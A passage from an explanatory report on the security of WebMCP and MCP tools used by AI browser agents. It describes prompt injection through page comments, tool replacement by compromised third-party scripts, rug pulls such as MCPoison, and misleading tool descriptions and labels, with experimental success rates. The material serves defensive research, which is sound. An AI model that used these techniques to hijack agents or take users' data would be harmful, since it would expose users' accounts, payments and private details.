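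Sharing makes these problems larger. Zheng and colleagues present agents' ability to use each other's functions as an advantage. But a shared function runs in the session of whoever uses it, with that person's accounts, and its author may never have tested it under those conditions. The number of tools matters too. According to Lou and colleagues, SkillWeaver produced an average of 88 tools per site in the WebArena benchmark, many of which agents never used. WALT produced eight, few enough that a person could reasonably read the scripts before allowing them.

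There is some evidence about the quality of shared collections, though not specifically for browser tools. An *agent skill* is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a scan by Liu and colleagues of 42,447 skills, 26.1% of which had at least one vulnerability. This suggests that people publish many skills without checking them carefully. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the skills were malicious, because a vulnerability can be an honest mistake.

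*TRUSS* (2026) proposes adding security checks to the process that writes skills. Each candidate skill is run, and any violations are used to revise it before it enters the library. This would fill the most obvious gap in SkillWeaver and WALT, at least for harmful behavior that appears during the test runs.

### How much an agent's setup exposes

The harm this code can do depends on the browser it runs in. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of agent: extensions in the user's own browser, agents that start a clean browser on the user's computer, and agents that use an isolated browser on a remote server. Some remote agents can stay signed in between sessions.

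The researchers built a travel website and gave agents ordinary tasks on it, such as summarizing a page. They posted comments and images on the site containing injected instructions disguised as helpful advice for the task. At least one attack succeeded against each of the four agents they tested, but the consequences were very different.

| Agent and setup | What it could reach | What the attacks achieved |
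|---|---|---|
| Do Browser, an extension in the user's browser | Open tabs, signed-in accounts and saved passwords, plus local files if the user allowed it | Joined a video call with the camera and microphone on, leaked a Facebook password, and posted a false confession on Twitter |
| Browser Use, a clean browser on the user's computer | Local files, and accounts it signed in to during the task | Sent a system file to the attacker's server |
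| OpenOperator, a remote browser that kept nothing | No local files or existing sign-ins | Reloaded a page until the agent crashed |
| OpenAI Operator, a remote browser that could keep sign-ins | Accounts the user had signed in to there | Posted an embarrassing comment, went to a different website, and gave a false summary |

Shapira and colleagues report success rates of 80% to 100% across the attacks, but these are for models from 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The column on access will stay accurate for longer, because a model that makes fewer mistakes still has access to the user's passwords if it runs in the same extension.

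Operator posted the comment after the user had asked it to handle the task "end-to-end" while the user was away for coffee. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator post anything without asking first when the user's instructions left out that phrase.

A clean remote browser would be the safest place to try a `book_table` tool from a stranger, since the tool could make a bad booking but couldn't reach the customer's email. It would be less convenient, though, because the customer would have to sign in again to use a saved card or loyalty points. Signing in would also give the tool some of the access that the setup was meant to withhold.

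### The dispute over Comet's built-in extensions

An extension can also have access beyond the browser. *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, published in November 2025 by the browser security company SquareX, describes two extensions that came with Perplexity's Comet browser. They didn't appear in the browser's list of extensions, and users couldn't turn them off. One carried out the agent's actions, and the other collected browser data and monitored the first. The agent's extension could use an MCP interface to run commands on the user's computer, which websites and ordinary extensions normally can't do directly.

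According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, the two extensions could communicate only with Perplexity's `perplexity.ai` subdomains, so an attacker would first have to compromise one of those sites or an extension. In SquareX's demonstration, a malicious extension impersonated one of Comet's extensions and ran ransomware on the computer.

Perplexity called this "fake security research". Its spokesperson told Help Net Security, in *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, that the video showed a person turning on developer mode and loading the malware by hand. The company also denied that Comet ran local commands without consent, saying that users had to set up local MCP servers themselves and confirm any further commands. SquareX replied that it had not installed a local MCP server, that no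 permission prompt had appeared, and that other researchers had reproduced the result. It said it had loaded the extension by hand only to show what the interface allowed, and that attackers were more likely to get in through a flaw in Perplexity's website.

The companies also disagree about the disclosure. SquareX said it reported the problem on 4 November and got no answer. Perplexity said it couldn't open the report and that SquareX didn't respond when asked for access.

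Perplexity disabled the interface after SquareX published its findings on 19 November, "out of an abundance of caution", according to SecurityWeek. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reported that SquareX's demonstration then failed with the message "Local MCP is not enabled".

The two accounts of consent may both be partly right. Perplexity described how users were supposed to set up local tools, while SquareX described what happened when other code called the interface directly. SquareX, which sells browser security products, showed that the interface could run commands but didn't demonstrate a working attack from an ordinary website. Someone who can persuade a user to turn on developer mode and load an extension can already do damage in other ways. Even so, before the update, a serious flaw in one of Perplexity's websites could have given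 an attacker control of its users' computers, and those users had no setting to prevent it.

Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, an independent analysis, found that one of Comet's built-in extensions also gives Perplexity's web app access to the user's browsing history, most-visited sites and tab contents. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agent products, found that Perplexity had a program for reporting vulnerabilities but found no published third-party security tests of Comet.

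## Tools that change after they have been checked

If Perplexity had published a security test of Comet, it would have covered only the version tested. A single update after SquareX's report changed what the browser could do. Tools on web pages can change much faster. For example, a restaurant's page can add, remove and replace tools while a customer's agent is making a booking, and honest sites have good reasons to do so.

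### How a tool list changes during a visit

As scripts load, they add tools to the page's list. If two tools have the same name, the browser keeps only the first one registered, and this rule also covers tools made from HTML forms. Searchfox's *Duplicate declarative tool registrations do not crash and only register the first*, a shared browser test, gives two forms the same tool name and checks that the browser registers only the first.

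A script removes a tool with an *abort signal*, a standard browser object that lets one piece of code tell another to stop. The script creates a controller and passes its signal to the browser when it registers the tool. When the script later uses the controller to trigger the signal, the browser takes the tool off the list, and any script in the page can then register a new tool under the same name. Klepper and Beaufort note that since Chrome 153, removing a tool no longer has to break calls that are already running. This prevents half-finished bookings, but a site that withdraws a faulty tool can't count on the removal to stop a call already under way.

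According to minutes from 19 March (W3C), the community group had already agreed that nobody should be able to remove a tool that someone else registered. The group first decided that a script would have to hand back the whole tool, including its function, to remove it, but soon switched to abort signals. In both designs, knowing a tool's name isn't enough to remove it. But scripts in a page share an environment, so if the site's code exposes the controller that triggers the abort signal, another script could use it to remove the tool.

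Victor Huang told the same meeting that single-page applications, such as a shopping flow, would often remove tools. The restaurant's app might offer `find_table` on the search view, `book_table` once the customer has picked a time, and `cancel_booking` on the account view. React, Angular and Vue, popular frameworks for such apps, have experimental support for tying a tool to part of the page, so that the tool appears and disappears with that part. This keeps the checkout tool from being left behind on a help page, but the list of tools can then change with almost every click.

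Agents have had trouble keeping track of tools that change. *Feedback from a complex SaaS* (McManus, 2026) describes a large business application made of several smaller apps, each with its own tools. An agent could open the right app by calling a navigation tool. With a Chrome extension connected to Gemini, the agent then got stuck because it didn't detect new tools until the user sent another prompt. Claude Code with the MCP-B extension did detect new tools partway through a prompt, but it sometimes checked before the app had registered them, so McManus had to make the navigation tool wait one second before it returned.

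On 26 November, Chrome for Developers described `waitForToolsUntil`, a method added in Chrome 160 that lets a page ask agents to wait while its tools change. The page passes it a promise, a JavaScript object that represents unfinished work, and the browser tells agents not to read the tools until the work is done. A page can call the method several times. The tools count as ready when every promise has settled or after ten seconds, whichever comes first, so a page can't block agents forever. In Chrome's example, a single-page app asks agents to wait while it removes the old view's tools and registers the new ones.

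This should be more reliable than a fixed delay, but it isn't a security check, because a promise also settles when the work fails. If another script already holds the name `book_table`, the restaurant's registration will fail, and Chrome's example code will still report the list as ready. The agent then reads a list that contains the other script's booking tool instead of the restaurant's.

### Where a check stops being valid

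Security engineers have long called this kind of problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then relies on the outdated check. A page tool goes through several checks between development and a customer's booking, and each one can go out of date.

| Check | What it covers | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The site reviews its code before release | The scripts the site wrote | Third-party scripts, which suppliers can update on their own servers |
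| The agent reads the tool list | The definitions on the list at that moment | Any tool, before the agent calls it |
| The user approves a tool | What the agent showed the user | The function behind the name, during this visit or the next |
| The browser validates the inputs | The format of one call | What the function does with the inputs |

An agent can shorten the second gap by reading the tool list often. Stagehand, a browser automation library, takes a fresh copy from the browser each time a program requests the tools. Khushal Sagar told the community group in June that Gemini in Chrome gets the page's current state after a tool has run and sends every tool to the model at each planning turn (minutes in W3C, 2026). An agent that does this will usually have the current definition, but it may not detect that the definition differs from the one the user approved earlier.

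WebMCP gives agents little help in detecting when a tool has changed. In Chrome's published example, the entry that `getTools` returns has a name, a description, an input format, annotations and an origin, but no version number or fingerprint. An agent therefore has to keep its own copy of the entry and compare. The browser also sends a `toolchange` event when the list changes, but a legitimate change of view can look just like an attack, because in both cases one tool can disappear and another appear under the same name. An agent that raised an alarm every time would produce too many false alarms to be useful on an ordinary shopping site.

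A tool's function can also change while its definition stays the same, and comparing definitions won't detect this. Developers do this partly for convenience. Functions written in frameworks such as React can keep old data, so a booking function might still use a party of two after the customer has changed it to four. The simplest fix is to replace the function and leave the description unchanged.

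At its June meeting, the group discussed a related request for an `updateTool` method. The developer who proposed it cited a music app, where a tool for removing songs from the queue is useless while the queue is empty. Dominic Farolino replied that a site can already remove the tool and register it again. Mozilla's Ben VanderSloot saw a stronger case for replacing only the tool's function, since that would leave the model's context unchanged. The group decided to sketch a way to update the parts of a tool that the model doesn't see, and to put off the rest until agent developers could show that they needed it.

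The group chose the part of a tool that is harder for reviewers to monitor, because a change to the description at least reaches the model. But the new method would give attackers little they don't already have. A tool's function can already call other code or follow instructions from a server, and that code or those instructions can change at any time. An official update method might even help if browsers recorded its use.

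The group was also exploring ways for a site to declare, before any of a page's scripts run, which tools the page will have. An agent could then compare the live tools with the declared list. In June this was only an idea, meant to help agents plan, and the group did not mention security.

### Redefinition after approval on MCP servers

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer on MCP servers, where they call it a *rug pull*. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, uses the term for a provider that maliciously changes an approved tool's functions, data access or permissions after the user has consented. In its example, a user installs and approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool, and the provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the user sees no new request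 for approval.

The proposal attributes the problem to two behaviors of MCP clients, the programs that connect an AI application to servers. A client typically doesn't fetch and verify the full definition again before each call, and it may not ask the user again if the name and version look the same. Caching adds to the first problem. BigCommerce's *tool resynchronization*, documentation for the e-commerce company's own MCP server, explains that the server works out the correct tool list for every request, but that agents typically reuse a copy over several turns. The server returns an error if the agent calls a tool that has been removed, but there is no such warning if the tool still exists and now does something else.

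A description that changes after an audit is only one kind of rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, also lists servers that start sending requests to a different address, gain a backdoor behind an unchanged interface, or have software dependencies that turn malicious. Its last example is gradual drift, where each change is too small to attract attention. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the weakness to the protocol, which has no version pinning for tool descriptions and doesn't identify them by a fingerprint of their contents.

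The best-documented case is MCPoison, a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* credits its discovery to researchers at the security company Check Point and lists it as CVE-2025-54136. Cursor kept a configuration entry for each MCP server, including the command that starts it. Once the user had approved an entry, Cursor continued to trust it even after someone replaced the command. Cursor tied approval to the entry's identity rather than its contents, according to *Rug-pull after approval*, a page in the documentation of the security scanner Herkos. Version 1.3 of Cursor fixed this by asking for approval again after any change, even an extra space.

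MCPoison differs slightly from the rug pull that most papers describe, because the tool's description never had to change. According to Herkos's documentation, its scanner would miss the changed command because it compares descriptions, not commands. The case also weakens the statement in *MCP-38* that current MCP clients don't alert users when a definition changes. By then, at least one client prompted users again when its server settings changed, though that is narrower than monitoring every tool definition.

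*MCPGuard* (2025) reports a case closer to the usual description, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool that supplied a "fact of the day" was modified to also send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker's phone number, while still appearing to deliver trivia. The paper calls this a real-world example. But PolicyLayer, a vendor's security reference, looked for rug pulls in April 2026 and found working demonstrations but no confirmed attack on a production MCP system with named victims, so the WhatsApp case is probably best counted as a demonstration.

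An MCP rug pull requires the server's operator to turn malicious or lose control of some part of the server. Page tools can change more easily, because browsers commonly fetch a page's scripts again on later visits, and some of those scripts come from companies that the site doesn't control. If a customer approves a restaurant's `book_table` tool on Monday and the agent remembers the approval by the tool's name, that approval also covers whatever code the restaurant and its suppliers send on Tuesday.

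### Replacing tools in a test bed

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee and colleagues measured what happens when a page's tools change while an agent is using the page. As in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, the attacker was a compromised third-party script. One server hosted a normal page and its tools, and a second acted as the script's compromised supplier and collected any stolen data. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

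Each of the four tasks had a correct sequence of three tools. In the checkout task, the agent had to inspect the cart, apply a coupon code and then pay. In the sales task, it had to fetch the week's figures, write a report and email it to management. In the knowledge-base task, it had to search for articles on AI safety, open one and save it. In the driver task, which the researchers rated the most severe, it had to check the version of a graphics driver, download a new one and run the installer. Without an attack, the agents completed most of these tasks.

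The malicious tool sent off its inputs as soon as an agent called it, so every call counted as a successful attack. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent finished the user's task. They mention 40 runs for one model under one attack, and the other percentages are consistent with 40 runs each.

Researchers tried two ways of replacing a legitimate tool with a malicious one. The first used the legitimate tool's abort signal to remove it during the session, then registered the malicious tool under the same name. The second registered the malicious tool first, which kept the legitimate one off the list.

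| Replacement | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the tool and taking its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Registering the name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

These rates reflect the tool list more than the models. An agent that needs to inspect a cart and finds one tool with the right name will call it. It can't see the code, so it has very little reason to suspect the tool. Both replacements also succeeded every time against two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to fix the problem, which seems right for replacement. Misleading descriptions, which they also tested, worked less often, and their success depended much more on the model.

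The low completion rates offer little protection, because although a customer will probably notice a failed checkout, the data has already been taken by the time the agent stalls. In the logs, the agents usually stalled at the first step, after the malicious tool had interrupted the sequence. The researchers attribute this to the way they built their malicious tools, and they expect a more careful imitation to let many more tasks finish.

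### What the timing result means for a frozen list

The researchers also varied the moment at which they removed and replaced the tool, and the results were all or nothing.

| When the replacement happened | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Before the agent started | 100% |
| After the agent had read the tool list, before the model chose a tool | 0% |
| After the model had chosen a tool, before the agent called it | 0% |
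| After the first call | 0% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the attacker must replace the tool before the agent first calls it. That can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the three failures the attacker also replaced the tool before the first call. The attack succeeded only when the replacement came before the agent had read the list of tools. Perhaps the test program kept using the tools it had read at the start, so later replacements never reached it. The paper doesn't confirm this.

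In the main experiment, the replacement also happened during the session, after a "predefined trigger condition" had been met, and it succeeded 94% of the time. The researchers say this differed from replacing the tool before the agent started, but they don't explain why replacing it during the session usually worked in this experiment and never worked in the other.

The agent could read the tool list once, before it starts, and ignore every later change. This would stop a script that swaps the tools after the agent starts, but not one that replaced them earlier, and replacement before the agent started succeeded in every run. Third-party scripts often load with the page, before the customer has asked the agent for anything. The agent would then keep the malicious `book_table` for the whole visit, and might also ignore the restaurant's attempt to correct it.

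Freezing the tool list would also break the sites that benefit most from page tools. McManus's first agent in effect had a frozen list during each prompt, so it could open the right app but do nothing there. An agent could instead freeze the list for one view and read it again when the view changes, with `waitForToolsUntil` signalling when the new list is ready. But the agent could then read a list that someone had already altered each time the view changed.

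A saved copy of the tool definitions protects the agent from a changed description, but not if the agent still calls the tool by name and the browser runs whatever function now has that name. To prevent that, the browser would have to tie the call to the specific tool whose definition the agent read.

Lee and colleagues recommend giving each tool a permanent internal identifier when a script registers it. Before each call, the agent would check that the tool's identifier, owner, input format and annotations still matched its plan. Removing, replacing or editing a tool would cancel the plan or make the agent check again. They didn't build this, so it is unknown how often it would interrupt an ordinary shopping task. They did test a simpler ownership rule that restricts who may reuse a tool's name, and neither replacement attack succeeded under it in their simulation.

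### How far the results carry over to real browsers

The experiment ran its page in a real browser, but instead of Chrome's own version of WebMCP, the page's tools used a *polyfill*, JavaScript that imitates a feature the browser lacks. The agent ran in a separate program outside the browser. This setup matters most for the timing result, which depends on when the agent reads the tool list and how a call finds its function. Gemini in Chrome sends the model a new list at every turn, so it may not ignore a late replacement as the test program did. Registering a name first is more likely to work in Chrome too, because the draft specification has the same first-come rule.

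The attacker in the experiment knew which tools the task needed and made a fixed change at a fixed moment. A real attacker might adapt to what the agent did, but would often know less about the customer's task, although the names of a shop's tools are easy to find out. The experiment began with a script that was already compromised, so 94% and 100% are the chances of success after a break-in and don't measure how likely the break-in is.

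The tasks were short, and the failed replacements all concerned the start of a task. The 0% result after the first call is therefore not evidence of safety in an hour-long session in which an agent moves through a large application and meets new tools in every part of it. The researchers also didn't test whether people would notice a replacement, for instance because the booking never appeared on the page.

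Newer models have superseded all three models in the main experiment. A newer model might do better by noticing that the cart tool had returned something odd and stopping before it gave the payment tool a card number, but the cart tool would already have received the data sent to it.

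## Descriptions, labels and results that mislead the agent

An attacker can get a customer's details from a restaurant's booking page without replacing its `book_table` tool. A script in the page can add another tool, with a description that falsely presents it as a required step before booking. The agent calls the added tool and sends it the customer's name, phone number and any other details it includes in the call. It then books the table with `book_table` as usual, and the customer gets a confirmation.

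### How a tool's wording steers the model

The model's only information about a tool is the tool's definition, and even an honest definition is meant to influence the model's behavior. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that a description cover what the tool does and when to use it. A restaurant might reasonably tell agents to call `find_table` before `book_table`, since a booking for a full evening would fail. A malicious description can give the same sort of advice, but an agent that rejected every description with such advice would also reject honest ones.

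Text can mislead an agent in four ways, and they differ mainly in who wrote it.

| Problem | Who wrote the text | Example on the restaurant's site |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a name or description | Whoever registered the tool, such as a compromised advertising script | An added tool's description presents it as a required step before booking |
| False annotations | Whoever registered the tool | A tool that cancels bookings has a read-only label |
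| Harmful text in results | An outsider whose text the honest site passes on | The restaurant's own review tool returns a review containing a prompt injection |
| Ambiguous wording | An honest developer | `confirm_table` could mean checking a booking or making one |

In December 2025, the community group also considered the reverse attack, in which an agent passes harmful text into a tool to manipulate a model that the site runs (minutes in W3C). Johann Hofmann wanted to leave such attacks out of WebMCP's threat model, though he thought a note in the specification might help.

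### The labels a tool's author can set

Klepper and Beaufort define three annotations that matter for safety. The tool's author sets them when registering the tool, so a malicious script that registers a tool also sets that tool's annotations.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads information and changes nothing | False | `find_table` |
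| `consequentialHint` | The tool does something significant, with real-world or irreversible effects | False | `book_table`, if it takes a deposit |
| `untrustedContentHint` | The output includes data that the tool's author doesn't vouch for | False | `get_reviews` |

The read-only and consequential labels help an agent decide whether to ask the user before a call. The untrusted-content label marks output that the agent should handle more carefully.

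The community group had trouble deciding what the consequential label should mean. At its meeting in May, Hofmann favored labelling actions by whether they are reversible (minutes in W3C). Drafting an email is reversible and sending it isn't, but the group couldn't easily classify a calendar invitation that goes to other people. Victor Huang thought it might be both consequential and destructive. Dominic Farolino suggested putting such details in the tool's description, but Hofmann replied that the label was meant for the software around the model, not the model itself, so that the software could withhold risky tools from a model it didn't fully trust. The group resolved only to collect use cases. Chrome's later definition covers significant actions as well as irreversible ones, so developers don't have to choose between the two criteria, but they still have to judge what counts as significant.

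MCP's annotations have more cautious defaults than WebMCP's. MCP clients should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and deals with outside sources (Model Context Protocol, 2026). WebMCP's defaults also treat an unlabelled tool as one that may change something, but they don't flag the tool as consequential or its output as untrusted. If a developer forgets to label a payment tool, it has the same annotations as a tool that changes the font size.

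Developers of MCP servers often omit tool annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that only 325 used them. Among the tools' descriptions, 65% gave only the basic function and just 7% included any security guidance.

Labels can also be false. When MCP's designers first discussed annotations, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and telling clients not to rely on hints from untrusted servers. Deciding trust by server works less well on a web page, where the restaurant's tools and a compromised advertising script's tools come from the same origin, so a customer who trusts the restaurant would end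 up trusting both.

Trusting a label that marks a tool as consequential is much safer for an agent than trusting one that marks it as read-only. If an attacker falsely labels a tool as consequential, the user may have to answer an unnecessary question, whereas a false read-only label may lead the agent to skip a question the user needed to see. An agent could therefore act on "consequential" labels and ignore read-only labels from sites it has no reason to trust, but it would then interrupt users more often on honest sites.

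### Persuading an agent to call an extra tool

Lee and colleagues tested misleading descriptions with the same three models and four tasks that they used for tool replacement. This time the attacker added a tool that the task didn't need and described it as one the agent should always call before one of the legitimate steps.

A second version put the instruction near the start of a 1,203-word description and filled the rest with text about compliance standards. A third combined a misleading description with another trick, which one of the paper's tables lists as an annotation and another table lists as taking over a tool's name. The annotation seems more likely, because agents completed most tasks in this version but few when the attacker took over a name.

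| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combined | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

The combined version did barely better than the description alone. The models differed most on the very long description. Claude never called that tool in 40 runs, while Gemini called it more often than the tool with the short description. The researchers suggest that the padding may have made Claude less likely to choose the tool, and that Gemini treated wordy definitions as more authoritative.

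Newer models were not always more resistant. The short description fooled Claude Opus 4.6 half as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it fooled in 75% of runs. But it fooled GPT-5.4 in 78% of runs, slightly more than the 72% for GPT-4o.

The attacks worked better when the tool appeared early. The short description succeeded in 82% of runs when the attacker added the tool before the agent had handled any sensitive data, 62% when the attacker added it afterwards, and 28% when the attacker added it just before the agent's final action. Since agents did call tools that appeared partway through a task, the test program must have picked up changes to the tool list at least some of the time. A list frozen at the start therefore can't fully explain why late *replacements* always failed in the same paper.

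### Changing one field at a time

To find out which parts of a tool definition influence the agent most, the researchers ran a smaller test. They changed only the definition and kept the task, timing and malicious behavior the same. In the input-format version, the field descriptions encouraged the agent to include sensitive information.

| Misleading part of the definition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success |
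|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral baseline) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Description | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Read-only label | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Input format | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Description and read-only label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Description and input format | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

The description succeeded in 93% of runs here but only 59% in the main experiment. This is probably mainly because the 59% is an average over four tasks, while the 93% comes from a single task, apparently the sales report. The malicious tool's name also suggested routine business record-keeping, which fits a report for management much better than it does a graphics driver update.

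An average over four tasks can hide large differences between them. Claude's 38% in the main experiment corresponds to 15 of 40 runs. If each task had ten runs, the attack could have fooled Claude in all ten runs of one task and only five of the other thirty. The paper doesn't break the results down by task, so the real split may have been different.

Every model's score in the smaller test is a multiple of 20%, so the test may have used as few as five runs per model. If so, the difference between 93% for the description and 87% for the read-only label would be a single run out of fifteen.

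The 87% figure needs more caution than the 93%, because the neutral baseline lacked the read-only label and also had a different, neutral name. Lee and colleagues separately tried the label across all four tasks, with another tool name and a mild description, and it succeeded in only 6% of runs. Gemini never called that tool, although it always called the one in the smaller test. If the four tasks included the one from the smaller test, the choice of task can't explain this, so the name or the rest of the wording must have made a large difference.

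The fairest comparison would be a tool with the same business-like name, a neutral description and no label. The closest in the table is the input-format version, which GPT-5.4 never called. This suggests that the label influenced GPT-5.4. The label's effect on Claude is harder to tell, because the extra text in the input format may have made Claude less likely to call the tool. When the researchers added that text to the misleading description, Claude's rate fell from 100% to 0%.

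In the same study, a tool with a plausible business name succeeded in 39% of runs across the four tasks. The researchers credit the name alone, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same tool as warning that skipping it could cause problems, so the figure doesn't cleanly isolate the name's effect. The evidence is firmer that agents don't call unfamiliar tools just because they are available. A tool with a neutral name and a neutral description failed every time, on all three models and all four tasks.

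### Why a finished task hides the attack

When an attacker replaced a legitimate tool, agents finished only 17% or 18% of tasks, so the customer lost data and still got what they asked for in at most 18% of runs. With the short misleading description, the attack succeeded in 59% of runs and agents finished 81% of tasks. Those figures add up to 140%, so the attack must have succeeded and the agent must have finished the task in at least 40% of runs.

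The extra tool doesn't interfere with the task because the legitimate tools still work. Agents also finished 81% of tasks when the added tool had a neutral definition and they never called it. A site owner who monitored only how many bookings the agents completed would therefore see no sign of the attack.

A customer who receives the right booking has little reason to investigate, though Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice the extra tool call. A list of the agent's calls would show it, but the customer would have to know that booking a table doesn't require it. The tool's title might not help either, because the attacker can choose that too. According to the *security privacy questionnaire*, browsers show users the title that the tool's author supplied.

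### Harmful text in an honest tool's results

The restaurant's `get_reviews` tool can work as described and still pass a prompt injection to the agent, because anyone can write a review. Chrome for Developers (2026) calls such results "contaminated outputs" in its guidance for agent builders and treats them separately from malicious tool definitions. This distinction is useful because the two need different defenses. Confirming that the restaurant registered the tool and never changed it does not stop an injection in a stranger's review.

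The restaurant can at least warn the agent with the untrusted-content label, which Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends for tools that return text written by users or data from other sources. The label can also suit tools that mainly write data. In one example, Klepper and Beaufort put it on a tool that adds an item to a to-do list and then repeats the item's text in its result.

But each tool has only one such label. If a tool returns opening hours together with reviews, the label covers both, so the agent can't use it to tell which part came from the restaurant. A working group on MCP annotations is considering labeling individual responses as well as tool definitions.

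A label also doesn't make the model better at resisting what it reads. The Model Context Protocol post points out that the software around the model can respond to the label instead, for example by requiring more approvals for the rest of the session once the agent has used a tool with untrusted output.

The damage depends on what else the agent can do. The post describes an attack researchers demonstrated with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP server for reading the calendar, and a tool for running code on the user's computer. Reading the calendar would have been fairly harmless without the code tool. The developer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". An annotation on `get_reviews` can't show whether the agent also has access to the customer's inbox.

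Lee and colleagues' percentages don't indicate how often a malicious review would succeed, because they tested tool definitions, not the results of honest tools.

### Input fields that ask for too much

The clothes shop in Huang's slides has a tool that asks for age, location and pregnancy as well as a dress size. The shop can request these details without lying in the tool's definition, because the inputs match the format and the description is accurate. A read-only label would also be true, since searching for dresses changes nothing on the site. But the label doesn't cover what the site learns, so an agent that skips confirmation for read-only tools could hand over all these details without asking the user.

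The shop can also mark fields as required. If the browser enforces the input format, a call without an age will fail, and the agent has to supply the user's age, make one up, ask the user or give up. Chrome's rule that agents should share only what a tool strictly needs is hard to apply here, because the agent can't see whether the function uses a required field. It has to judge whether the request is plausible. For example, a shop might need a location to calculate delivery costs, and a maternity shop has a good reason to ask about pregnancy.

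The input-format test by Lee and colleagues recorded whether agents called a malicious tool and sent it data from the task. The test is relevant here, but it didn't measure how many unnecessary personal details agents supplied to a tool the user wanted.

Agents can reveal too much about a user even when nobody asks. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* calls this "natural agentic oversharing" and distinguishes what an agent states outright from what others can infer, and what it writes from what it does. For example, an agent that knows the user is pregnant might search only for maternity dresses, and the shop could infer the pregnancy without a `pregnant` field. Removing unnecessary fields helps, but it doesn't stop an agent from revealing the same facts through its actions.

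### Ambiguous names from honest developers

Huang's other shopping example is a tool called `finalizeCart`. The name could mean showing the final contents of the cart or completing the purchase. If the user only wanted to look and the agent buys everything, it isn't clear who is responsible. The site could blame the agent for misunderstanding, or the agent's maker could blame the site for a bad name. Huang asks whether sites should have to test their wording with different browser agents, and perhaps in different languages.

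He notes in his slides that this is not really a security concern. It can happen without an attacker, but the user has still paid for something she didn't want. A dishonest shop could also choose an ambiguous name on purpose and call the result a misunderstanding. In a discussion of the W3C's security interest group, Tom Jones worried that an agent could order goods on his credit card and leave him with the bill. He wanted a separate layer to test an agent's results against what was intended.

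Better names would prevent many of these mistakes. Chrome advises developers to distinguish between starting an action and carrying it out. In its example, `create-event` creates an event immediately, while `start-event-creation-process` takes the user to a form. Shopify makes a similar distinction in *Web MCP tools*. Its `proceed_to_checkout` tool only takes the shopper to the checkout, and placing an order is a separate step that needs the shopper's confirmation. Shopify also has a `cancel_cart` tool, whose description makes clear that it empties the cart, although the name might suggest cancelling an order.

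Developers can test how a model interprets their wording. Chrome for Developers' *Evals for WebMCP* describes tests that pair a user's request with the tool call it should produce. For example, a request for a small pizza should lead to a call that sets the size to small. A shop could add a request to see the cart and check that the model doesn't call any tool that spends money. These tests cover only the models and phrases the developer tries, and a shop can't try every agent its customers might use.

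The consequential label is most useful in cases like this, because an honest developer knows whether `finalizeCart` spends money. If the developer sets the label, an agent that respects it will ask the user before buying, even if the model misclassified the tool as one that only opens the cart.

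## Asking the user or a reviewer for approval

An agent can ask the user to approve a single call, such as buying what is in a cart. It can also ask before it first uses a site or tool, or when a tool has changed since the user approved it. Each kind of approval gives the approver different information and leaves different gaps.

| Approval | What the approver sees | What the approval covers | What gets past it |
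|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | The site's address, or the tool's name, description and labels | Usually the whole site, or anything with that tool's name | Whatever the function really does, and tools that appear later |
| After a change | The new definition, or a notice that something changed | One version of the definition | New code behind an unchanged definition |
| Of a single call | The tool's name and inputs, or a summary of them | Ideally those exact inputs, once | What the function does with the inputs |

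Approval can come from the user or from another reviewer. A company can have its security team read a tool's code before employees use it, and an agent's maker can have a second AI model review each call. But a customer booking a table sees only what the browser or the agent shows, which doesn't normally include code.

### Approving a site or tool before first use

ChatGPT's built-in browser and Microsoft Edge ask the user to approve websites, not individual tools. According to OpenAI, an arrow appears in ChatGPT's address bar if the site offers tools, and clicking it lists what each tool does and whether it can make changes. ChatGPT can use a tool even if the user hasn't opened this list. A user who lets ChatGPT use `restaurant.example` has in effect let it choose among all the tools on the page, including any added by a compromised advertising script.

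Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes three settings for Edge's agent. "Light" lets it work on most sites without asking, "Balanced" makes it ask about less common sites, and "Strict" makes it ask about every site. When Edge asks, the user can always allow the site, allow it for a single action, or cancel. Microsoft recommends Balanced, which avoids many prompts, but a popular site can still load a harmful third-party script.

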